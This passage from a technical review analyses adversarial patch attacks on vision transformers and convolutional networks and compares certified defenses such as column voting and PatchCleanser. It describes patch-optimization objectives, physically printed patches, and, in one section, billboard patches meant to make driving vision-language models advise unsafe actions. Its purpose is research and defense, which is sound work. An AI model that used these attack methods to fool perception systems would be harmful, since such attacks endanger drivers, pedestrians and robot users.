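The white-box ranking does not hold for ready-made patches. In a 2026 test, such patches did much less damage to transformers than to convolutional networks, but much of the difference may be because the patches were optimized on other convolutional networks. Experiments with printed patches, object detection and segmentation confirm that transformers are vulnerable, but few include a comparable convolutional network.

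### What a printed patch has to survive

In the single-image tests of 2021 and 2022, the attacker knew the model, the photo and the exact pixels the patch would cover. Someone who prints a sticker may know none of these. The sticker's angle and distance from the camera can vary, and the printer and the lighting change its colours. Gu and colleagues found that moving a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless against either kind of network, so their 61.5% fooling rate for DeiT-small is little evidence of how well a printed sticker would work.

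To make a patch that survives such changes, an attacker optimizes its average effect over many of them. *ImageNet-Patch* uses this objective for a patch δ and a target label y:

minimize E_A [ Σ_m Σ_j L(x_j ⊕ Aδ, y; θ_m) ]

A is a random shift and rotation, E_A is the average over all of them, and ⊕ pastes the transformed patch onto photo x_j. L is the classification loss of the network with weights θ_m, which is low when that network predicts the target label. The sums run over 20 photos and three networks. The patch can move up to 68 pixels from the center in each direction, which gives 137 × 137 = 18,769 positions per photo, and it can rotate by up to 22.5 degrees.

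A patch for a single image has to work in only one of these cases, but a universal patch has to work reasonably well in most of them, so attackers usually make it larger. The patches in *ImageNet-Patch* measure 50×50 pixels, which is about 5% of the image and nearly ten times the area of one tile.

If a strong attack optimized on a model rarely fools it, the model is probably robust. A low success rate is weaker evidence of robustness when the attacker doesn't know the model and optimizes the patch on a different one, because the patch may fail only because the two models respond to different patterns.

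### Patches that fool transformers at any position

In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Mingzhen Shao trained a generator network to make patches, which the paper calls G-Patches, instead of optimizing the pixels directly. Training repeats three steps:

1. The generator, which has five convolutional layers, turns random noise into a patch.
2. A program pastes the patch at a random position on a photo.
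3. The transformer under attack classifies the photo, and the generator's weights change to make the target label more likely.

The transformer's own weights stay fixed. These are the shares of originally correct photos that received the target label:

| Patch size | Share of image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
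| 80×80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Against ViT-B/16, a patch with the area of nine tiles nearly always fails. But when Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a patch for one photo and one position, a single tile produced the chosen label in 42.7% of cases. An attacker who wants a patch to work anywhere needs a larger one, as Kazoom and colleagues' results at random positions also suggest.

Swin was the easiest of the three to fool, although Gu and colleagues had found it about as robust as convolutional networks against a one-tile patch. Shao suggests that Swin's emphasis on low-level features makes it less robust. Its small tiles may also help this attack. A patch can have only 16 different offsets from Swin's grid of 4×4-pixel tiles, compared with 256 from a grid of 16×16-pixel tiles, so the generator has fewer offsets to cover in Swin's first layer.

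The patches remained effective after some of the changes that printing causes. A patch kept more than 80% of its original success rate against ViT-B/16 when its brightness range was halved, and shifting its colours changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

Shao then printed patches on A4 paper with a laser printer, placed them beside objects and photographed the scenes with a phone, indoors and outdoors. Some photos show tilted views or a bent sheet. The patches still fooled ViT-B/16 in the published examples, but the paper gives no success rate for them. It also includes no convolutional network, so it doesn't show which kind of network is easier to fool with a printed patch.

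According to the paper, patches must be exactly aligned to work against transformers but not against convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues' one-pixel shift doesn't support this contrast, because it disabled patches against both types of model.

### Ready-made patches from convolutional networks

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted the ten patches from *ImageNet-Patch* onto 5,000 photos and tested ten networks. They also added natural noise to the patched photos. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, did the most damage to most of the networks. These are some of the robust accuracies:

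| Network | Kind | No patch | Patch | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Convolutional, used to make the patches | 66.62% | 10.45% | 0.30% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional, used to make the patches | 76.08% | 29.78% | 1.64% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 78.30% | 46.45% | 2.72% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Convolutional | 78.06% | 51.62% | 5.30% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.70% | 60.85% | 12.49% |
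| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 85.10% | 82.68% | 62.84% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer with local windows | 85.74% | 83.71% | 66.09% |

Comparing the transformers with SqueezeNet or ResNet-18 is unfair, because *ImageNet-Patch* optimized its patches on those two networks and on AlexNet. ResNet-50 is a better comparison. The patches still lowered its accuracy by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 2 for each transformer.

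Model size doesn't explain the gap. Swin-Tiny is only slightly larger than ResNet-50, and VGG-16, with about 138 million parameters, is larger than ViT-B/16 but lost 32 points.

A more serious problem is that all three networks used to make the patches are convolutional, and ResNet-18 is closely related to ResNet-50. The transformers may have done well because the patches exploit features that only convolutional networks share. Making a second set of patches on transformers and testing it on both kinds of network would show how much this matters.

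Training could also contribute, since Kumar and Agarwal didn't match it across the networks. *ImageNet-Patch* compared groups of networks, and those trained on far more data had the highest robust accuracy.

Even so, where the patches came from may not explain the whole gap. Naseer and colleagues' transformers also resisted universal patches better than ResNet-50 did, and in that test the patches came from the models under attack. Transformers may therefore have a larger advantage against universal patches than against single-image patches.

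Kumar and Agarwal attribute the transformers' lead to global attention. This explanation doesn't fit Swin-Tiny well, because the model's attention is mostly local and it still did slightly better than ViT-B/16 against the patches alone.

The results with noise are harder to interpret because the comparison leaves out noise without a patch. Noise alone may explain some of ResNet-50's fall from 60.85% to 12.49%, and transformers tend to tolerate natural corruption better anyway. But noise also led the models to choose the patches' target labels more often. With impulse noise, the share of photos given the target label rose from 7.04% to 30.34% for ResNet-50, from 0.71% to 5.70% for ViT-B/16 and from 0.67% to 8.68% for Swin-Tiny. Noise alone would rarely produce one particular wrong label, so the noise probably made the patches more effective against all three models.

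### Very large patches on newer transformers

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report that patches designed for convolutional networks transfer to transformers. In their introduction, they describe making patches on YOLOv5, a convolutional object detector, and testing them on transformers. In their method section, however, they describe adapting a technique for attacking convolutional person detectors and optimizing patches against transformer classifiers, apparently with a separate patch for each target. If so, they showed that the technique also works against transformers, but did not show that a finished patch transfers.

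They first trained four transformers to decide whether an image shows a person. They then counted how often a patch made each model miss the person:

| Pretrained model | Missed people | Optimization steps |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, listed as trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 40.04% | 3,024 |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% | 5,328 |
| ViT-B/16, listed as trained on standard ImageNet | 66.40% | 4,015 |
| DINO | 99.97% | 3,039 |

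Cools and colleagues conclude that pretraining data and method strongly influence robustness. The differences in robustness between similar architectures make this plausible, but the attacks also differed in length. The attack on the second ViT-B/16 ran for about a third more optimization steps than the attack on the first.

The patches were also large, covering 30% to 60% of the image at random positions at test time, so they could have caused errors just by hiding the person. Random-noise patches of the same size and position would show how many errors come from hiding alone, but Cools and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

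The 65.17% figure for DINOv3 needs particular caution because it may include many people whom the model would have missed anyway. After fine-tuning, the model found only 68.58% of people in ordinary test images, so it missed about 31% without any patch. A separate table gives its accuracy before the attack as 94.20%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Cools and colleagues didn't print any of their four digital patches, although the optimization simulated creased fabric, rotation and changes in lighting. They also didn't test a convolutional classifier.

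### Object detection

A small patch can make a detector miss objects on the other side of the photo. Lovisotto and colleagues showed this in 2022 on DETR, which passes the output of a convolutional backbone through a transformer. They placed a patch near the top-left corner of 100 COCO photos and optimized it for 1,000 steps to make the detector treat objects as background. To focus on distant objects, they ignored any box more than half covered by the patch.

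The largest patch measured 64×64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image. Average precision was:

| Convolutional backbone | No patch | Classification loss | Classification and attention losses | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

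Adding the attention loss lowered the precision of DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone by almost 30 points. The loss remained effective with smaller patches, and a 48×48 patch reduced precision to 9.80, compared with 37.89 for the classification loss alone. The same kind of loss usually lowered the accuracy of ViT and DeiT by only a few points once the attack used momentum.

Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that DETR is especially fragile where its convolutional backbone meets the transformer, because the backbone can produce very large values. If they are right, DETR combines a weakness of each kind of network, because the convolutions turn the patch into a token with extreme values and attention spreads that token's influence to the rest of the image.

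Most of the damage must have passed through one token, since restoring that token undid almost all of it. The patch could also have reached distant objects through ResNet-101's convolutions, without attention, because their receptive fields are large enough for a patch to influence positions up to about 500 pixels away.

This is strong evidence of a weakness in DETR's attention, but it doesn't show that DETR is less robust than a convolutional detector. Showing that would require attacking a detector such as Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, photos and patch size. The attention loss wouldn't apply to Faster R-CNN, but an attacker could use another loss suited to its design. The backbone also matters a great deal. Under the combined losses, DETR scored 21.03 with ResNet-50 and 2.07 with ResNet-101.

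*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tests an attack on both convolutional and transformer-based detectors, using only their output scores. By a strict criterion, the attack suppressed detections in 89.7% of cases for Faster R-CNN, 77.5% for YOLOv5 and 59.1% for YOLOS, the transformer-based detector.

YOLOS did best here, but the attack had no access to gradients. Among classifiers, weak attacks overstated the robustness of transformers more than that of ResNet-50, so a white-box attack could change the detectors' ranking. The three detectors also differ in many ways besides their use of attention. The same paper includes a pilot with printed patches, which tested different viewpoints and objects.

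*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that whole-image noise made on DETR models transferred well to other DETR variants but had only a limited effect on Faster R-CNN. Patches might behave differently, but the result shows why an attack made on one family can make the other look robust.

### Segmentation for driving

A segmentation model assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, optimized one universal patch for each of seven models, six convolutional networks and one transformer (SegFormer). Each 200×200-pixel patch sat in the center of a 1024×2048 street scene and covered about 1.9% of it.

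The score is mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted areas for each class overlap with the true ones. A perfect score is 1. Unlike Cools and colleagues, Shekhar and colleagues used patches of random noise as a baseline:

| Model | Random patch | Patch made for this model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.035 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.061 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.086 |
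| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.108 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.130 |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.363 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.385 |

SegFormer lost far more than five of the six convolutional models, as the white-box results for classifiers would suggest. But the sixth, BiSeNetV2, lost slightly more than SegFormer and over six times as much as BiSeNetV1. A study with only one convolutional model could therefore have found either kind of network more robust, depending on the model chosen.

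The attacks also differed in length. Because SegFormer needed so much memory, Shekhar and colleagues used one image per update for 15 passes through the data, compared with six images per update and 30 passes for the convolutional models. SegFormer's patch therefore received about three times as many updates, though each used only one image.

Patches made for one model barely transferred to the others, never lowering their scores by more than about 0.002 compared with random noise. This was true even between the three sizes of PIDNet, so the lack of transfer from SegFormer to the convolutional models is not evidence of anything specific to transformers. Optimizing a patch on several models at once, as *ImageNet-Patch* did, might have made it transfer better.

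In the example images, convolutional models mostly made errors near the patch, while SegFormer also made errors far from it. In one case, it labelled distant sky and vegetation as "building". Shekhar and colleagues attribute this to self-attention. The pattern agrees with the damage to distant objects in DETR, but they illustrate it with four scenes and don't measure how errors change with distance from the patch.

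Shekhar and colleagues did not test these patches on the road. During optimization, they varied the scenes but always placed the patch in the center of the image without transforming it, so it wasn't optimized to work at other positions or viewing angles.

### Does a shared visual encoder help a patch transfer?

Many newer systems process images with a visual encoder, usually a vision transformer, and pass its output to a language model. Since several systems may use the same or similar encoders, a patch that fools one system could also fool others.

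Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether patches made for one driving model also worked on others, using three models in a simulator. They placed the patches on bus shelters and billboards to try to provoke unsafe advice, such as accelerating toward a pedestrian. For every pair of models, a patch's success rate on the new model was between 73% and 92% of its rate on the model it was made for.

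They attribute the strongest transfer to similar encoders in two of the models, Dolphins and LeapVAD, but their figures give this explanation only limited support. In the pedestrian scenario, the patch made for LeapVAD succeeded slightly more often on Dolphins (65.2%) than the patch made for the third model, OmniDrive (61.7%). But on LeapVAD, the patch made for OmniDrive, whose encoder is supposedly less similar, succeeded more often (68.5%) than the one made for Dolphins (62.1%).

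Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, provide clearer evidence. They attacked OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA's developers built it from Prismatic-7B, a public model that combines vision and language. Pang and colleagues made patches on three such public models and measured how often OpenVLA completed simulated tasks with a patch covering 5% of its view:

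| Source of the patch | What the source shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 68.75% |
| Random noise | – | 48.98% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Part of the encoder design | 48.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Type of language model, but not the encoder | 43.78% |
| Prismatic-7B | Encoder and language model | 33.20% |

Random noise alone lowered OpenVLA's score by almost 20 percentage points, so the Prismatic result would be misleading without a noise baseline. The Prismatic patch lowered the score by another 16 points, three times as much as the LLaVA patch did. Prismatic and LLaVA both use Llama 2 as their language model, so Pang and colleagues conclude that sharing a language model isn't enough for strong transfer.

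The encoder probably explains an important part of the difference, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Prismatic is OpenVLA's direct ancestor, so the two models also share the layers that connect vision to language and the language model's starting weights. PaliGemma's patch was no better than noise despite the model's related encoder design, while LLaVA's patch did a little better even though LLaVA has a different encoder.

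Patches may not transfer even to a model derived from the one they were made on. Patches made on PaliGemma hardly affected π0.5, a robot model derived from it, which completed 93.6% of tasks with the patch and 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because training for robot control changed many of PaliGemma's weights, and because π0.5 refines each planned movement over several steps, which may smooth out the patch's effect.

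## Why do certified patch defenses work better with transformers?

Certified patch defenses work better with transformers because transformers are better at classifying photos with large parts hidden. These defenses classify many partly hidden copies of a photo and combine the answers. Their proofs assume that the attacker controls the answer for every copy that shows any of the patch, so being easily fooled by patches doesn't put a network at a disadvantage. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photo, certified accuracy is 3 to 13 percentage points higher for transformers than for ResNets. Differences in training and model size probably account for part of that lead.

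### Small receptive fields

Early certified defenses for ImageNet used convolutional networks with small receptive fields. In an ordinary ResNet-50, by contrast, each position in the final grid can draw on 483×483 pixels, more than the whole photo. *PatchGuard* tested a ResNet-50 on 5,000 photos with a patch covering 3% of each. The patch raised the share of grid positions that favored a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photos.

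BagNet, a network built much like a ResNet, can have a receptive field of only 17×17 pixels, so each position scores the classes using its own small square of the photo. If the positions are eight pixels apart, a 32×32 patch can affect at most a 6×6 block of them, or 36 out of 676.

The values at those 36 positions can still be very large, so they could dominate an ordinary average. Clipped BagNet prevents this by capping the values. *PatchGuard* instead looks for a small region with unusually strong evidence for one class and masks it, leaving it out of the total. The attacker's values there are therefore either large enough to be masked or too small to outweigh the rest of the photo.

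Both defenses greatly reduce accuracy, because a 17×17-pixel square may show fur or metal but rarely enough to tell one of 1,000 classes from another. Clipped BagNet classifies 49.5% of clean ImageNet photos correctly and *PatchGuard* 54.6%, compared with 80% to 90% for good undefended networks. Against a 32×32 patch, which covers about 2% of the photo, their certified accuracies are 7.1% and 26.0%, respectively. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because a defense can't certify a photo that it misclassifies.

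### Voting over narrow columns

A plain vision transformer can't use this approach, since its tokens exchange information across the whole image from the first layer. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a method that restricts the image instead of the network. Their method, derandomized smoothing, treats a 224×224 photo as follows:

1. Make 224 copies of the photo. Each copy shows one column 19 pixels wide and is black everywhere else. There is one column for each horizontal starting position, and columns that run past the right edge continue at the left.
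2. Classify each copy separately.
3. Count the answers as votes and return the class with the most.

A patch can change a vote only if the copy shows part of the patch. Suppose the patch is 32 pixels wide and occupies horizontal positions p to p + 31. A column that starts at s covers positions s to s + 18, so it overlaps the patch when s lies between p − 18 and p + 31. There are 50 such starting positions. In general, a patch of width m touches at most

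Δ = m + b − 1

columns of width b, which here gives 32 + 19 − 1 = 50.

In the worst case, all 50 of these copies voted for the winner before the attack and vote for the runner-up afterwards. The winner loses 50 votes and the runner-up gains 50, so the lead shrinks by 100. The result is therefore safe if

votes for the winner > votes for the runner-up + 2Δ

or, in this example, if the winner leads by more than 100 votes.

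Suppose a patch can switch at most 50 votes. If 170 copies of a photo vote "dog" and 54 vote "cat", the lead is 116. The worst possible patch reduces the result to 120 against 104, and "dog" still wins. If a second photo gets 160 votes for "dog" and 64 for "cat", the lead is only 96, and a patch that switched all 50 votes would make "cat" win by 114 to 110. The second photo gets no certificate, even though a real patch might not switch that many.

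The winning class needs 163 of the 224 votes if all the others go to one rival class, but 110 are enough if the others are scattered so that no rival has more than nine.

Wider columns are easier to classify, but more of them overlap the patch. With 37-pixel columns, a 32-pixel patch overlaps 68 columns, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes for the prediction to be certified.

This argument does not depend on the network or on how the attacker made the patch. It holds even if the attacker knows the network's weights and the voting rule, provided the patch is no wider than the defender assumed.

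### Transformers in place of ResNets

The method works only if the network can recognize objects from narrow strips, each showing about 8% of the photo. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, compared transformers with ResNets at this task. They fine-tuned every network on 19-pixel columns and used the same voting procedure for all of them. These are the results on ImageNet, with certified accuracy against a 32×32 patch:

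| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 photos, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
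| ViT-B | 86 million | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

The transformer has the higher certified accuracy in every pair, although it is the smaller network. The defense also reduces ViT-S's clean accuracy by 16 points, compared with 25 for ResNet-50.

Salman and colleagues attribute the transformers' lead to self-attention, which lets them focus on the visible strip from the first layer. ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the individual column copies, consistent with the earlier experiments on blacked-out tiles.

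However, the 13-point gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 overstates the effect of architecture. In the table, ResNet-50 does worse than the smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that training on 19-pixel columns didn't suit it. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel columns instead, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. Wider columns improved ViT-S by at most 1.3 points. With the best width for each network, the gap shrank to about 6 points.

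Even those 6 points may not come entirely from architecture. The transformers started from DeiT's published weights and the ResNets from a standard public collection. DeiT's training recipe includes CutMix, which may help the transformers learn to classify photos with parts missing. Repeating the test with a ResNet trained on DeiT's recipe would show how much of the gap remains.

### Dropping the hidden tokens

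Classifying 224 copies takes 224 times as long as classifying one photo, unless the network can skip the black areas. A transformer can skip them. Salman and colleagues removed every token whose tile was completely black, as in the occlusion tests of Jain and colleagues. They removed the tokens after adding the position vectors, so the remaining tokens still carried their original locations, and accuracy on the copies barely changed.

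A 19-pixel column usually overlaps two columns of tiles and occasionally three, which leaves 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. Most of the computation in these models grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so dropping the other tokens should make them about seven times faster, which is consistent with the measured times. An undefended ViT-S takes 0.4 seconds for 1,024 photos. At that rate, all the copies would take about 90 seconds, but the shortened version takes 14.

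Using only every tenth column cuts ViT-B's time further, from 31.5 seconds to 3.2, which is about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50 takes. ViT-B's certified accuracy falls from 38.3% to 36.9%, and its clean accuracy from 69.3% to 68.3%.

### Hiding the patch with two rounds of masks

Column voting hides more than 90% of each copy, which lowers clean accuracy. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photo, *PatchCleanser* usually uses 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, each hiding only 8% of the photo. The masks form a 6×6 grid, and neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits completely inside another.

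One of the 36 masked copies is sure to hide the whole patch, but the defender doesn't know which one. Taking a majority vote wouldn't work, because the attacker may control most of the other copies. Always trusting the odd one out wouldn't work either, since the attacker could also produce a false odd one out. *PatchCleanser* therefore tests the minority answers with a second round of masks:

1. Classify the photo under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that label.
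2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add each of the 36 masks on top of it.
3. If all the resulting answers agree with the minority answer, return it. If they don't, discard it.
4. If no minority answer survives, return the majority answer.

The defender can certify a test photo without running an attack, by checking that the network classifies the clean photo correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks, 666 combinations in total.

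To see why, suppose a photo of a dog passes this test and an attacker then adds a patch that makes the network answer "cat". The network still answers "dog" when a mask hides the patch, so "cat" can't be the unanimous answer in the first round. If "cat" is a minority answer, it can't survive the second round, because one of the added masks will hide the patch and the network will answer "dog" again. If "dog" is the minority answer, it survives, because the patch is already hidden and the network classified the same masked photos correctly in the test. The defense returns "dog" in every case.

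The method works with any image classifier. *PatchCleanser* compares three, all fine-tuned on photos with large random areas masked out. The ResMLP in the table cuts the image into tiles but has no attention, like MLP-Mixer:

| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
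| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The defense lowers clean accuracy by less than one point and achieves far higher certified accuracy than column voting. Certified accuracy is 9 points higher for the ViT than for the ResNet. The ViT's better clean accuracy explains only part of this gap, because the defense also certifies a larger share of the photos that the model gets right, 74% for the ViT and 65% for the ResNet.

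But the ViT is also more than three times as large as the ResNet, so this comparison controls for less than Salman and colleagues' does. ResMLP does only slightly better than the ResNet, which suggests that attention matters more than tiles. A smaller ViT would have made the comparisons with both ResNet and ResMLP more informative.

### Why doesn't the transformer's weakness matter?

A plain ViT is often easier to fool than a ResNet, yet it makes the better base for a certified defense. This is possible because the proof relies on the network's predictions for copies of the image in which the patch is hidden. It assumes the attack succeeds on every copy in which the patch is visible, so the certificate doesn't measure how well the network resists a patch it can see.

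In an invented example, a transformer and a ResNet both classify a photo by column voting. On the clean photo, the transformer's votes are 170 for "dog" and 54 for "cat", and the ResNet's are 150 and 74. A patch then switches all 50 votes it can reach in the transformer, but only 25 in the ResNet. Both networks still answer "dog", by 120 to 104 and by 125 to 99. The ResNet resisted the patch better, but it gets no certificate because switching all 50 votes would overturn its original lead of 76. The transformer gets one because it recognized the dog in more strips, which gave it a lead of 116.

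Certified accuracy can therefore understate the ResNet's robustness by more than the transformer's. If a transformer leads by 10 points in certified accuracy, the defender can prove a correct result for 10 more photos in every 100, but this doesn't show that the defended transformer would survive 10 more attacks in every 100 in practice.

A patch defense can be effective even when the network inside it is fragile. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 32×32 patches to attack a modified ViT on 500 ImageNet photos, and it classified none of the attacked photos correctly. PatchCURE, a faster relative of *PatchCleanser* that used the same ViT, classified 62.2% of the same photos correctly.

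The guarantee applies only when the network is used with the full masking procedure and the attacker stays within the assumed limits. On 500 test photos, *PatchCleanser* had a certified accuracy of 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate patches covering 1% each, which required a larger set of masks designed for two patches. It was 20.5% against a single 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

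### Recovering the label or detecting the attack

The defenses described so far guarantee recovery, which means they return the correct label despite the patch. Other defenses guarantee only detection, which means they either return the correct label or raise an alert. Detection is easier to prove, so its certified accuracies tend to be higher.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) presents a detector for vision transformers that needs no extra training. It runs the transformer many times, each time stopping the other tokens from attending to a different block of tiles. This sets the block's attention weights to zero, however high its attention logits are, so a patch there can't capture attention. Together, the blocks cover every position the patch could occupy. The detector accepts the label if all the runs agree and warns the user otherwise.

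One round is enough for this purpose. If the network classifies the clean photo correctly in every run, the run that excludes the patch still gives the correct label after an attack. The attacker can change the labels from the other runs, but then the labels disagree, which triggers the warning.

Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photo, Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 67.1% and a clean accuracy of 81.8%. The 67.1% is not directly comparable to the 62.1% for *PatchCleanser* with a ViT, because Huang and colleagues guarantee that an attack will be detected, while *PatchCleanser* guarantees a correct label. The gap between the certified and clean accuracy means that nearly 15% of clean photos get the correct label but fail the agreement test, so they would trigger a false alarm.

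An attacker can also exploit the warnings by using a patch that triggers one on every photo. The system then gives no answer, which may be acceptable when a person can take over but is a serious problem for a driverless car.

*PatchCleanser* shows how much the type of guarantee matters by testing Minority Reports, an earlier detection defense, with the same ViT and masks. Minority Reports can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, which reached at most 74.3%. When its clean accuracy was about 84%, similar to that of *PatchCleanser*, both defenses had certified accuracies of around 60%.

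Huang and colleagues say they use the ViT's tolerance of hidden regions to compensate for its weakness against patches. They don't include a ResNet for comparison and couldn't easily do so, because a ResNet has no attention weights to set to zero.

### Are CertMask's figures certified?

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report much higher figures for recovery, 75.5% with a ViT and 68.5% with a ResNet. Their appendix presents both under the heading of a patch covering 2% of the image, but the figures in their main results come from different settings. The ViT's 75.5% is for a 2% patch and a 48-pixel mask, and the ResNet's 68.5% is for a 3% patch and a 56-pixel mask. With matching settings, the gap is a little smaller:

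| Patch size | Mask width | ViT-B/16 | ResNet | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 pixels | 77.6% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| 2% | 48 pixels | 75.5% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 3% | 56 pixels | 74.0% | 68.5% | 67.9% |

The ViT scores 5 to 6 points higher than the ResNet in each row, which matches the ranking in *PatchCleanser*. These figures may not be certified accuracies, which is a bigger problem.

*CertMask* uses only one round of masks, placed so that six of them each completely hide a patch at any position. If the model predicts the same class for every masked copy, the defense returns that class. If the predictions differ and some class appears exactly six times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority prediction.

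Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems about this design, but all of them concern whether the masks cover the patch and how many masks that takes. None proves that the final rule returns the correct label, and it is easy to construct a case in which it doesn't. Suppose the six copies whose masks hide the patch give "dog" and all the others give "cat". The rule then correctly returns "dog". Now suppose the patch fools one fewer copy, so that a copy whose mask hides only part of the patch also gives "dog". "Dog" then has seven votes, so the rule about six no longer applies, and the defense returns the majority answer, "cat".

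Another result suggests that the figures measure something else. With a 3% patch, the reported accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when only one mask hid the patch at each position, and it fell to 74.0% with six. With one mask, the rule returns any class that appears exactly once, and an attacker could easily make a wrong class do so.

This pattern would make sense if the procedure only checks that a clean photo keeps its correct label under each single mask, since more masks give the network more chances to fail. In that case, the figures could be valid guarantees of detection if any disagreement triggered a warning, but they still wouldn't be comparable with the 62.1% that *PatchCleanser* guarantees for recovery.

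The single round in *CertMask* may not save much computation either. For a 32×32 patch, its formula gives 1,176 masked copies per photo. *PatchCleanser* needs 36 when the first-round predictions agree, as they usually do on clean photos, and about 1,300 in the worst case.

Among defenses with a sounder basis for recovery, the best figure Lyu and colleagues cite for a 2% patch is 64.9%, from a ViT trained with a method called MSGreedyCutout. That is less than three points above the original result in *PatchCleanser*.

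### Certifying a photo that may already contain a patch

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test photos whose labels they know. A system in use has no labels, and the photo it receives may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues studied whether a defense can certify its answer for a particular photo under these conditions.

The test with pairs of masks can't certify the answer for a photo that has already fooled the network, though the defense can still recover the correct label. Without a known label, the defender has to check whether the answer for every masked copy matches the answer for the unmasked photo. If a patch has changed the unmasked answer from "dog" to "cat", the mask that hides the patch gives "dog", and the check fails.

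Column voting can certify an attacked photo if the winning label has a large enough lead on that photo. The clean original differs from the attacked photo only inside the patch, so if no single patch could change the result, the original must get the same label. Guaranteeing a certificate after every possible attack requires a much larger lead on the clean photo. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, an attack can cut the lead by 100 votes, and more than 100 must remain for the certificate, so the clean photo's lead has to exceed 200 out of 224 votes.

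MRCert, the defense that Zhou and colleagues propose, extends the masking approach by using up to four masks at once. To certify an attacked photo, it looks for one mask after which the answer stays the same under every choice of three more. The comparison below uses ImageNet, 32×32 patches and a ViT for every defense. VOT is a voting defense, and the last column gives the share of photos for which the defense can certify both the clean photo and every version with one patch:

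| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert offers the stronger type of certificate without the low clean accuracy of voting, but its ordinary certified accuracy is 14 points lower than PatchCURE's. When Zhou and colleagues ran real attacks with 32×32 patches, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 24.8% of the photos that had fooled the ViT, while PatchCURE certified none of them. The proofs don't cover attacks that use more than one patch.

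Zhou and colleagues chose a ViT because it already had the best results in many certified defenses, and they didn't test a convolutional network. Their results therefore give a newer measure of what a defended transformer can achieve, but estimates of its lead over ResNets still come from the older comparisons.

*CertVLA* (2026) applies a similar masking scheme to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Because these movements are numbers rather than labels, two masked predictions rarely match exactly. The defense accepts a movement predicted under one mask only if the predictions stay consistent with it when any second mask is added, as judged by a threshold set on clean images. It then combines these checks into a certificate for the whole episode, which does not cover whether the robot completes its task.
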